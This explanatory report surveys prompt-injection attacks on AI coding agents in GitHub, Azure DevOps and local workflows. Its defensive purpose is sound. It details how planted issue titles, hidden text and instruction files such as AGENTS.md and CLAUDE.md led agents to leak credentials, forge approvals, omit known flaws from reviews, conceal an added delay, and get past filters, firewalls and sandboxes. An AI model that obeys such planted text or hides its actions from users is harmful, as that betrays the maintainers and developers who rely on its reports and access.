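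At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unauthorised party used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program itself was identical to the previous release, but the package included a new instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. By 11:23 a.m. Cline had published a clean version and revoked the token. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity of about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Microsoft's threat researchers noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

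Cline describes the effect on users as low, and the facts support that. The company compared its published releases with the source code for the whole period of exposure and found no other unauthorised version. It also says nobody obtained user data. But the effect was low because of what the intruder chose to publish. The intruder could have used the same token to release an update that stole passwords from every computer that installed it.

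The unauthorised release certainly happened, but Cline does not trace how the publishing token reached the person who used it. Cline says an attacker could have used an issue title to obtain the token, but it does not identify the intruder or the issue that began the attack. This path is still the most likely explanation, because Cline credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs.

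Cline removed the issue-sorting agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, without a shell. It considers giving a model a shell in a job that reads untrusted text "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. For npm, the company replaced its long-lived token with a system in which each publishing job proves its identity to the registry, so there is no stored token to steal or forget. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one has stopped working.

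### Comment and Control

Cline had chosen a risky setting, but in April 2026 Guan and colleagues showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak credentials through what looked like normal use. Their name for the attacks, *Comment And Control*, is a pun on "command and control", the servers that attackers use to direct hacked computers. These attacks needed no such server because the instructions arrived and the stolen data left through GitHub.

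Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for security flaws. The action inserted the pull request's title into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run commands on a machine that held credentials. A malicious title led the agent to post the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token in its review, as though they were a security finding. The key and token also appeared in the job's log, which few people read. By default, GitHub does not give these secrets to pull requests from forks, so a stranger could use this attack only on projects that had chosen to supply them, for example through `pull_request_target`.

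The second target was Google's Gemini CLI action, which answers issues. An issue with a malicious title and several follow-up comments caused the agent to post its own Gemini key as a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent was better defended. It writes a pull request to resolve an issue, but only after someone assigns the issue to it. Guan's issue displayed a harmless request and contained hidden text, so a maintainer could assign it without seeing the instructions. GitHub had also added three protections around the model:

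- A filter removed sensitive values from the environment in which the agent ran commands. Other programs on the same machine still had them, and the agent could read them there.
- A scanner checked the agent's changes for secrets before they left. It looked for the usual formats, and the agent had saved the credentials in a different form.
- A firewall limited which sites the agent could contact. It had to allow GitHub, where the agent submits its work.

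The agent put four credentials into a pull request, where the attacker could copy them. The firewall failed in much the same way as the lists of approved domains in Copilot and Superhuman.

Anthropic responded by blocking the command that Guan had used to find the credentials. Guan points out that other commands reveal the same information, and that a list of forbidden commands will always be incomplete. He recommends instead giving an agent only the tools and secrets its task requires. For instance, an agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token with write access.

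### The dispute over disclosure

Anthropic paid Guan and his colleagues $100 for their reports, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. According to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, none of the three vendors assigned a CVE number or published a security advisory. Guan objected that some users still had vulnerable versions and "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack".

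The vendors did not answer Lyons's questions, but two of them had given Guan their reasons. Anthropic told him it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection. It added a warning to the documentation to use the action only on trusted pull requests, and recommended a GitHub setting that makes outside contributors wait for a maintainer's approval. By this reasoning, a project that lets strangers reach the agent is using it incorrectly.

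GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, saying that the problem was already known, that it did not present a significant security risk, and that staff had been unable to reproduce it. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to keep these credentials away from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid, calling the leak a known "architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict further. Guan reports no explanation from Google. A commentary republished by ThreatCluster criticises AI companies for too readily classifying flaws in their own products as expected behaviour, though it accepts that they can't fully fix prompt injection.

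A flaw that the vendor itself considers critical seems to warrant more than a mention in documentation, which people mostly read when they first install something. Anthropic had rated Guan's finding 9.4 out of 10 and changed its software in response. The vendors have some reason not to issue advisories, since an advisory normally tells people which versions are faulty and which one to install instead, and no version of these agents is immune to injection. But Microsoft had issued a CVE for EchoLeak, another prompt injection, after closing the leak.

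The lack of a published advisory matters most to careful users. A workflow file states which version of an action to run, and security guides commonly advise naming one exact version so that a hacker who takes over the action can't slip in new code. A project that follows this advice keeps running the old version until somebody edits the file. Many teams rely on software to warn them about outdated components, but this software looks for published advisories and gives no warning without one. Copilot's users don't have this problem because GitHub runs that agent on its own machines and can change it for everyone at once.

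Anyone running an old version of the Anthropic or Google action should update it, but the update alone doesn't make the agent safe to expose to strangers. Checking who can start the job and which secrets it receives is at least as important.

The unauthorised Cline release was handled more openly. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) listed it two days later with the exact version number, so that scanning tools could find it. But the entry covers only the bad package, and a scan would not have shown whether another project that had copied Cline's workflow was exposed.

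### Agents with access to other projects

In July 2026, two security companies showed the risk of letting an agent read text from outsiders in one project while it has access to other projects.

GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe an automated job in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. In *GitLost*, Levi tested one of these workflows for Noma Security in an organisation with a public and a private repository. Anyone could open an issue on the public one. When someone assigned an issue, the agent read it and replied with a comment. The agent also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

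Levi's issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automated rule assigned it, and the agent posted the contents of an introductory file from the private repository in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, and some attempts failed, but Levi kept varying the wording until an attempt succeeded. The repositories belonged to Noma, so nobody lost anything.

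Levi calls the vulnerability critical, but how much an attacker can reach depends on how an organisation configures the agent. An ordinary job's token only gives access to its own repository, so somebody has to grant wider access before an agent can read the organisation's other repositories. Withholding that access from any agent that answers the public would prevent this leak. Rewriting the agent's instructions would be a much weaker fix, because Levi got past GitHub's safeguards by rephrasing a request.

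The other case involved Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service that companies use to store code and manage software projects. Manifold Security published its finding on 21 July (*Invisible Ink*, 2026). The attacker already needed access to one project (Underhill, 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*), so the attack was a way to get from one part of a company to another. A contractor with access to a minor project might be in that position.

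Rankiteo's *Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Enables Silent Data Theft via AI Coding Assistants* describes a demonstration by Manifold in which an attacker submitted a pull request with hidden text in its description. A colleague then asked an agent to review the pull request. The agent was connected through Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps and had all of that colleague's permissions. It approved the pull request, started an automated job in an unrelated payments project, and copied a confidential internal page into a comment that the attacker could read.

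The approval may be the most troubling of these. Companies require a second person to review a change partly so that no single employee can alter the software. Here the attacker wrote the change and, in effect, approved it, while the record showed a colleague's name. *Invisible Ink* attributes the flaw to a gap in a safeguard that Microsoft had already built. Closing the gap would help, but the reviewing agent could not have touched payments if it had had access only to the project under review.

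### Flaws in the vendors' own workflows

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on the repositories in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their own coding agents. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that all three companies were running their default configurations. Other organisations use these defaults as a starting point and may have the same flaws.

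In Anthropic's repository, a malicious issue led Claude Code to run the researchers' code on the runner, where that code could read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches as the researchers continued testing. SC Media mentions another flaw that let attackers steal data through requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This time Anthropic assigned a CVE, CVE-2026-54316.

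Google's Gemini CLI was supposed to run only certain commands, but researchers got around the restriction and obtained credentials that could have let an attacker tamper with software that other people install. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity. It then changed how much Gemini CLI trusts its environment when it runs unattended, so some existing workflows would no longer work as before.

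OpenAI's workflow ran Codex in several stages that shared files, including AGENTS.md, which Codex loads as guidance. If an attacker got Codex to write to AGENTS.md in one stage, Codex would follow the attacker's guidance in the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now warns users not to trust the file. Underhill notes that other organisations with multi-stage workflows may still be exposed.

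| Case | Who could write the text | What the agent could reach | What happened | Fix or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Any GitHub user | All of its user's repositories | Demonstration: private details in a public pull request | Limit each session to one repository; GitHub later added a check for secrets |
| PromptPwnd, December 2025 | Any GitHub user | Gemini, Google Cloud and GitHub credentials | Demonstration: test credentials in an issue | Google changed the workflow in four days |
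| Cline, February 2026 | Any GitHub user | A shell, and a cache shared with the release job | Real harm: unauthorised release, about 4,000 downloads | Cline removed the agent, separated the cache and replaced its tokens |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Any GitHub user, if the project gave the job secrets | Model keys and GitHub tokens | Demonstration: credentials in comments and a pull request | Anthropic blocked one command and added a warning; fewer tools and secrets |
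| GitLost, July 2026 | Any GitHub user | Private repositories in the same organisation | Demonstration: a private file in a public comment | Withhold access to private repositories |
| Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Someone with access to one project | Everything the reviewer could reach | Demonstration: false approval, a job started, a confidential page copied | Limit the agent to the project under review |
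| Vendors' own workflows, August 2026 | Any GitHub user | Credentials on the vendors' runners | Demonstration: code execution and stolen credentials | Patches from Anthropic, stricter trust rules from Google, separate stages at OpenAI |

How far an attacker can get depends heavily on what else the runner is connected to. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that also started with a public issue and Google's Gemini action. The researchers found a file of cloud credentials and a faulty list of permitted tools, and ended up with editor access to a Google Cloud project. This took them well beyond GitHub, since an editor can change most of what a project contains.

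*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes an attack on the job that labels new issues for OpenAI's Codex. The attack again began with a prompt injection. Worty and Madder then escaped the sandbox meant to contain the agent and used GitHub's cache to work towards the package that OpenAI publishes on npm. Cline's post-mortem had described the same use of the cache to get from an issue-sorting job to a release.

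## Repository files that agents treat as instructions

Novee's attack on OpenAI's workflow depended on getting text into AGENTS.md, because Codex treats that file as guidance. Many repositories contain a similar file. An outsider who can edit one has more influence over the agent than they would through a pull request description, and the agent may load the edited file before any maintainer has accepted the change.

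### What an instruction file is and when an agent loads it

An instruction file is a plain-text file in a code repository that contains directions for a coding agent working on that project, such as which style to follow and how to run the tests. The usual names are AGENTS.md, which several agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which is specific to Anthropic's Claude Code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular and active repositories, found at least one of these files at the top level of 6,006 (26.3%).

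The agent automatically looks for AGENTS.md when a session starts, adds the contents to its prompt and keeps them there throughout its work, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026). Claude Code also loads a CLAUDE.md from a subfolder once it reads or edits a file there, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). By default, Claude Code skips AGENTS.md in a project that has a CLAUDE.md, so reviewers of these files need to know which agents the team uses.

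*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces Codex's standing instructions, which require the model to follow any AGENTS.md that covers a file it changes. If two of these files conflict, the one deeper in the folder tree takes precedence, so a maintainer who checks only the top-level file can miss one that overrides it. Direct instructions from the user or developer still override both. But Codex receives the top-level file along with the developer's message, which models are trained to give far more weight than tool results.

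Vendors can't simply remove this trust. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a project's real conventions have to reach the agent somehow, and a file the agent could ignore would not serve that purpose.

### How an agent comes to load a stranger's file

Only people with write access can change the instruction file in the project itself. But an automated reviewer usually works on a copy of the project with the proposed change applied, because it has to judge the result. If a pull request adds or replaces CLAUDE.md, the agent loads the new version as project guidance when it starts, with no indication that a stranger wrote the file or that nobody has accepted it yet.

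Isbarov and colleagues found this behaviour in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google's agent uses a file called GEMINI.md, and Anthropic's GitHub action instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an attack on the open-source project ambient-code/platform in February 2026. An account of the same name, which called itself an autonomous research agent, opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter another file, commit the change and post a false approval. Contrary to Anthropic's recommended settings, the project's workflow used `pull_request_target`, checked out the outsider's version of the code, had write access and let any GitHub user start the agent. According to the logs, Claude Code loaded the attacker's file.

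The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the instructions as an attack, refused them and warned the maintainers in its review. It did the same with a second pull request that presented the instructions as ordinary review policy. The workflow also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, so the model could not have altered files even if it had complied, though it could still have posted the false approval as a comment.

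### GitInject's attacks on live GitHub jobs

In a study published in June 2026 and later revised, Isbarov and colleagues examined what happens in a real GitHub job, with its real permissions and restrictions. For each run, their software created a public repository, installed a workflow and submitted a malicious contribution. When the job finished, the software checked what had changed and deleted the repository.

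The researchers tested eleven attacks on five workflows, which ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack made sense for every workflow, which left 23 combinations. In 15 of these, the attack succeeded with at least one model. The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

Six of the eleven attacks used instruction files, two each against Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's agents. One attack in each pair led the agent to publish a credential. In the other, the pull request added a security module with a deliberate flaw, and the instruction file discouraged the agent from reporting such flaws. Claude's review didn't mention the flaw, but Claude did report it when the researchers submitted the same module without the instruction file.

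A misleading review counted as a successful attack if it didn't mention the flaw. GitHub's records can't show whether a review did so, so the researchers used a Gemini model to judge the reviews and checked its results by hand.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. The first results column covers instructions in the text of an issue or pull request, and the second covers those in an instruction file.

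| Model | Text of an issue or pull request | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

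Six of the nine models refused every attack in the pull request's text, but four of those six complied with both instruction files. The team also compared the same attack in the text and in an instruction file, keeping the model and workflow unchanged. There were fourteen such comparisons across the seven models that an instruction file could steer. In ten, the attack worked only in the instruction file, and in the other four it worked in both places.

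The clearest case involved requests for the key that Google's agent uses to access its model. The request failed in all five runs against each of the three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's text, but succeeded every time when it was in GEMINI.md.

Wording doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, then tested each paraphrase against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both CLAUDE.md and the pull request's text. All twenty worked from CLAUDE.md, and none worked from the pull request.

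Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, resisted both instruction files, which suggests progress. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, complied with both. The experiment can't separate the effects of capability, training and the vendor's standing instructions. A project that relies on the model to refuse would have to test again whenever it changes models.

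The table omits an attack on the project's budget, in which an extremely long pull request makes the agent process and write a lot of text at the owner's expense. It worked against all four agents, including one running Claude Opus 4.7. Each pull request cost the owner $1.11 if the model complied and $0.32 even if it refused.

These results apply to projects that run an agent on outsiders' contributions without a maintainer's approval. The Claude and Codex review jobs used the safer `pull_request` trigger, but in such projects it gives little protection against a misleading review, because GitHub restricts what the outsider's code can do and not how the contribution influences the agent's judgement. Stealing the Gemini key required `pull_request_target`. The researchers had switched Google's workflow to that trigger, an option Google documents with a security warning.

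### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

An agent on any platform could have this problem if it loads instruction files from a contribution. Isbarov and colleagues adapted the two Claude Code attacks to GitLab, another code-hosting service, and to Hugging Face, again with five runs each.

| Attack and where the instructions were | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading review, CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
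| Misleading review, pull request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Credential theft, CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Credential theft, pull request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

On Hugging Face, the pull request's text was enough to steal a credential every time. The researchers suspect that the agent there gave this text the same authority as the instruction file, but they did not examine its inputs. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results are not evidence about GitLab's own agent, and the weakness on Hugging Face may come from how they built that workflow.

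### What simulated tests miss, and what five runs can show

Researchers usually test agents in a simulation, where software imitates the tools and returns made-up results. This takes few resources and harms nobody, but it can give the wrong result for a GitHub job. The simulation lacks the credentials that a real job leaves on the machine, so a model may follow the malicious instruction and still pass the test because it found nothing to steal.

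In the first version of their paper, Isbarov and colleagues compared live jobs with AgentDojo, a widely used simulation, on 100 combinations of attack, model and task. Eighty attacks succeeded live, and the simulation missed 57 of them, or 71%. For the revision, they compared three simulations on the 69 combinations that all three could represent, and only 14 of those succeeded live. The 71% therefore depends heavily on which attacks they included, and is less reliable than their explanation for the gap.

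Simulations can also overstate a risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed attacking a job that repairs failing tests. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the job never started from an outsider's fork because GitHub doesn't provide forks with some information that the workflow needed. A simulation's designers would have had no reason to include that rule, so the simulation would have reported a serious flaw.

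Live runs are slow, which is partly why there were only five of each. If an attack fails in all five, its true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 43%, using a standard 95% interval. An attack that succeeds in all five might work only 57% of the time. For an attack that never succeeds in n runs, the upper limit of this interval is about 3.84 / (n + 3.84), so 35 straight failures would bring the limit under 10%, and about 380 would bring it under 1%. Opus 4.7's refusals are encouraging, but there were too few runs to conclude that an outsider who submits twenty pull requests would fail every time.

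The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing their attacks, so some may no longer work. The workflows have also changed since then, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models.

### Which defences worked, and what they cost

The team then repeated the nine pull-request attacks with various defences in place. They also gave the agent five legitimate review tasks to see whether it could still do its job.

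| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Useful reviews | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| Don't leave the job's token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Misleading reviews, theft of the Gemini key, running up costs |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Misleading reviews, running up costs |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Both attacks through the pull request's text, running up costs |
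| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything, though the agent can't merge the change |
| Recommended set: the token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One misleading review through the pull request's text, running up costs |
| Refuse outside authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Nothing in this test |
| Recommended set, and refuse outside authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Nothing in this test |

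The first measure is to add one line, `persist-credentials: false`, to the workflow file. Without it, the standard step that copies a repository onto the runner also saves the job's token there, where the agent can read it. The setting did not prevent any useful reviews, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the step, with or without an agent.

Restricting the tools stopped the tested thefts because the agent could no longer run the commands they needed. It didn't prevent misleading reviews, because an agent can leave a flaw out of its review without running a forbidden command. Such reviews also make it less useful to let the agent advise but not merge, since a person may merge the change because the review was favourable.

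Markdown is the plain-text format of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, so removing Markdown files removes these instructions. But it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer, and it misses other formats. Google's agent also loads custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written as code, though the team didn't test either as a route of attack. Vendors add such features over time, so a project that blocks specific files will need to keep updating its list.

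Refusing outside authors has the best result of any single measure in the table. It reached zero because every attack in the test came from an outside author, and it would not help if someone had already merged a malicious instruction file. The table also understates the measure's downside, because outsiders get no automated review at all, which defeats the purpose for a project that installed the agent to cope with their pull requests.

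A maintainer can instead approve each outside job before it starts. The agent can't leak anything or spend money until then. Once approved, it has the same exposure as it would without this step, so the maintainer needs to look for instruction files before approving. Requiring an owner's consent for changes to CLAUDE.md, which Claude suggested in its review of the February attack, keeps a bad file out of the project, but it doesn't stop a reviewing agent from loading the file while the pull request is open.

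### Rule files that developers copy

A developer can also bring a malicious instruction file onto their own computer, where the agent typically runs with the developer's permissions. These may include access to personal files, company systems and the keys to several services.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reads its instructions from rule files, which developers share online. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes an attack that Pillar Security calls the Rules File Backdoor. The researchers wrote a rule file that seemed to contain ordinary advice on building web pages but also had hidden text. When they asked Cursor for a simple page, it added a script from a site that an attacker could control, and its reply didn't mention the script. They demonstrated the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

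The harm can reach people who never use the agent, because it ends up in the software and affects whoever visits the page. The harm can also last, since a rule file in a shared repository influences every later session by anyone on the team, and people who copy the repository usually copy the file too.

Both vendors told Pillar that users were responsible. Cursor maintained this after a second, more detailed report, and GitHub said that users must review what Copilot suggests. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began displaying a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text. The warning helps anyone who views the file there, but it doesn't address a malicious instruction that is visible in a long file nobody reads.

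Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often attacks through such files succeed. They added 314 malicious instructions to rule files from a popular public collection and had Cursor and GitHub Copilot reorganise the code of real projects. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the planted instruction's purpose, even if the command didn't finish. Between 66.9% and 84.1% of attempts succeeded in Cursor's automatic mode, depending on the project. On one project where they compared several set-ups, attacks succeeded less often in Copilot, at 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

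The 84% is the highest result from one product in mid-2025. The researchers had switched off the prompts that ask a developer to approve each command, and they ran each test only once. But they made little effort to disguise the instructions, so a skilled attacker might have done better. They also found that blocking the terminal would not be enough, because in a separate test of 314 attempts, 88% left malicious code in a project source file, where it would run when the developer next started the program.

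### A repository that looked clean

A repository can attack an agent without containing a suspicious instruction file. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published on 25 June for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrates such an attack. A developer downloaded an unfamiliar project and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude read the setup notes, installed the components and ran into an error. The error message included a setup step to fix it, so Claude ran that step. The step fetched and ran more code from a location the attacker controlled, which let the attacker operate the computer with the developer's access.

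The repository contained none of the final malicious code, so a scan of its files would not have found it. The attacker could also replace that code at any time without changing the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads. They advise developers to treat the setup scripts of unfamiliar projects as untrusted code until agents do this.

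The same attack would have worked on a person who followed the setup notes by hand, and people have been running strangers' installation scripts for decades. Claude made the attack easier by handling the error without asking the developer, who might otherwise have looked at the script. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many attempts they made, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

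### Whether the user's request matters

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attack's success depends on what the developer asks for. They planted data-stealing code in the build and test files of 20 real repositories and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 in them 1,920 times, varying the task, the style of the request and the extra guidance the agent received. The attacks did not involve instruction files. An attack succeeded if a planted secret reached the researchers' server.

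The attacks' success depended most on the task the user gave Codex. When the task was to run the project's tests, 45.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The difference is partly expected, since running the tests means running the files where the researchers had put the code. But Codex was also less suspicious when running tests. It warned the user in 8% of those runs, compared with 31% of set-up runs, although it read the planted file in most runs of both kinds. It tended to inspect the configuration during set-up, but treated test files as things to run when asked to run tests.

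The style of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 49%. In the example the researchers examine closely, Codex made 37 tool calls with the short request instead of 52, and never reached the test that contained the malicious code. This is evidence against their suggestion elsewhere that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly. Vague requests are therefore a poor defence, because they seem to reduce attacks by making the agent do less of its task. Requests full of typing errors led to slightly more thefts and fewer warnings, but the difference could be due to chance.

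Liu and colleagues had also varied the user's request in their study of rule files, on a smaller scale. For each request, between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded, even when the request didn't mention the rule file. The wording of the planted instruction made a much larger difference, with between 0 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeding.

Zhu and colleagues also tried adding security rules to the agent's guidance, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent then warned users more often, but the theft rate did not clearly fall, and the warning often came after the data had been stolen. A team relying on these warnings needs software that halts the agent as soon as it issues one.

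### When the attacker's code is already running

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack that looks similar, but the attacker starts with much more control because their code already runs during the build. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious software library and a small program that used it. A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions. It added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention the delay in its summary of the change.

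The attacker here first had to get a malicious library into the project, which already let them run code. NVIDIA reported the finding to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a malicious library and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. An outsider who can only open a pull request or publish a rule file doesn't have that access.

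Checking pull requests for instruction files would not have caught this one, because the library created it during the build. NVIDIA recommends fixing the exact version of each library, scanning libraries before use and watching for unexpected changes to files such as AGENTS.md.

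## What has been found in real inboxes and repositories

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far. The unauthorised Cline release and the pull requests from hackerbot-claw show that attacks also happen outside research, but two cases are too few to tell how often. Two researchers have now counted such attacks on GitHub. For email there are only scattered reports, nearly all from companies that sell mail security.

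### Counting hidden text on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026) reports a search of about 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The search covered all of the roughly 95 million public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. The other 47.6 million items came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

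Hidden text is common on GitHub. The raw text of a post can include comments that don't appear on the page. Projects use these comments for notes to contributors, and automated tools use them for bookkeeping. After the researchers' software discarded the routine markers that well-known bots leave, about 4.9 million items (3.4%) still contained hidden text. The researchers narrowed these down in four steps.

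1. A fast language model screened all of them and flagged 34,448 as possibly addressed to an AI agent.
2. A stronger model looked at those again and kept 13,141.
3. Software compared the hidden text with each project's templates, the forms that contributors fill in when they open an issue or pull request. GitHub copies a template's hidden notes into every new post, so the contributor seems to have written them. This step removed 7,890 items, or 60%.
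4. People read the remaining 5,251 one by one, checking the repository and sometimes its code. They kept 2,281, in 435 repositories.

That is about 16 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI per million items. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, about 24 times as many as the 43 that manual review found. The reviewers agreed with only 32 of the model's attack labels, and found another 11 attacks that it had labelled as something milder. A second reviewer labelled 243 of the items, including all 43 attacks, without seeing the first labels, and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

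### What people use hidden text for

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if its author tries to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. They define an attack by its intended victim because the same words can be harmless in one place and hostile in another. For example, a project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

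| Use | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent marks an issue as taken, so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A template tells agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
| Attacks | 43 (2%) | An outsider tries to get a project's agent to reveal a token |

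The total rate of findings rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026, mostly because more projects had begun to coordinate their agents this way. Attacks showed no clear trend. The monthly counts were 15, 5, 8 and 4, and a single account was responsible for 11 of the 15 in June.

Agents in real use follow some of this text. Fleet, a software project, has a template with an instruction for any agent filling it in to identify itself and its model. In the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined, the agent did so. The instruction was harmless, but it reached the agent the same way an attack would.

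### The 43 attacks

The 43 attacks were found among 142.7 million items, or about one in 3.3 million. In 19 of them (44%), the attacker wanted secrets the agent could read, such as a token. One of these looked like an ordinary bug report on Gemini CLI, the Google project that Daelman's team had copied for its PromptPwnd test. The attacker had hidden instructions in it meant to make the agent that looks for duplicate issues expose the job's GitHub token.

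In another 16 (37%), the attacker wanted the agent to do an extra task. Eleven of these were the same issue, which one account filed in 11 of its own repositories. Any agent that tried to fix the problem was supposed to star all the account's repositories first (a star is GitHub's version of a "like"). Another attacker requested a new command for a small Discord game and hid an instruction in the request to make the command give the requester a million points whenever anyone used it.

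The remaining eight (19%) were attempts to forge an agent's verdict. For example, an issue on a Microsoft project contained a fake note that someone had already reviewed it, to get it past the agent that decides which issues go forward. This kind of attack can work even if the agent has no access to secrets or a shell, as long as other software relies on its judgement.

More than half of the attacks (24 of 43) addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually the one that sorts issues. Nineteen (44%) were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a search software company. In nine, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so they must have read the project's workflow files beforehand. The account with the 11 identical issues lowers the first two shares. Of the other 32 attacks, three quarters addressed a project's own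 agent and 59% were on repositories belonging to one of the six vendors.

Some of the attackers were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security testers use to prove that an attack works, and researchers had already written about the agents in most of the targeted projects. The attackers' accounts that still exist had a median age of 2.8 years, so they were not throwaway accounts. Nakibly and Babo still count the six as attacks, because a real token sent to such a service has been stolen.

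At a follow-up check on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. One had been edited and eight were gone. Seven of those eight belonged to the account that had filed the 11 copies, and that account had deleted the repositories itself. Only one attacked project had removed the post. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates would still read it.

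A few attacks also appeared in READMEs, the introductory files shown on a repository's front page. Nakibly and Babo found four in the two million most-starred repositories, but only two were distinct, because each also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. They found none in 250,000 newly created repositories. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there usually requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users.

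### Why searching for suspicious phrases fails

A simpler approach is to search for phrases that attackers are known to use. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 such phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms.

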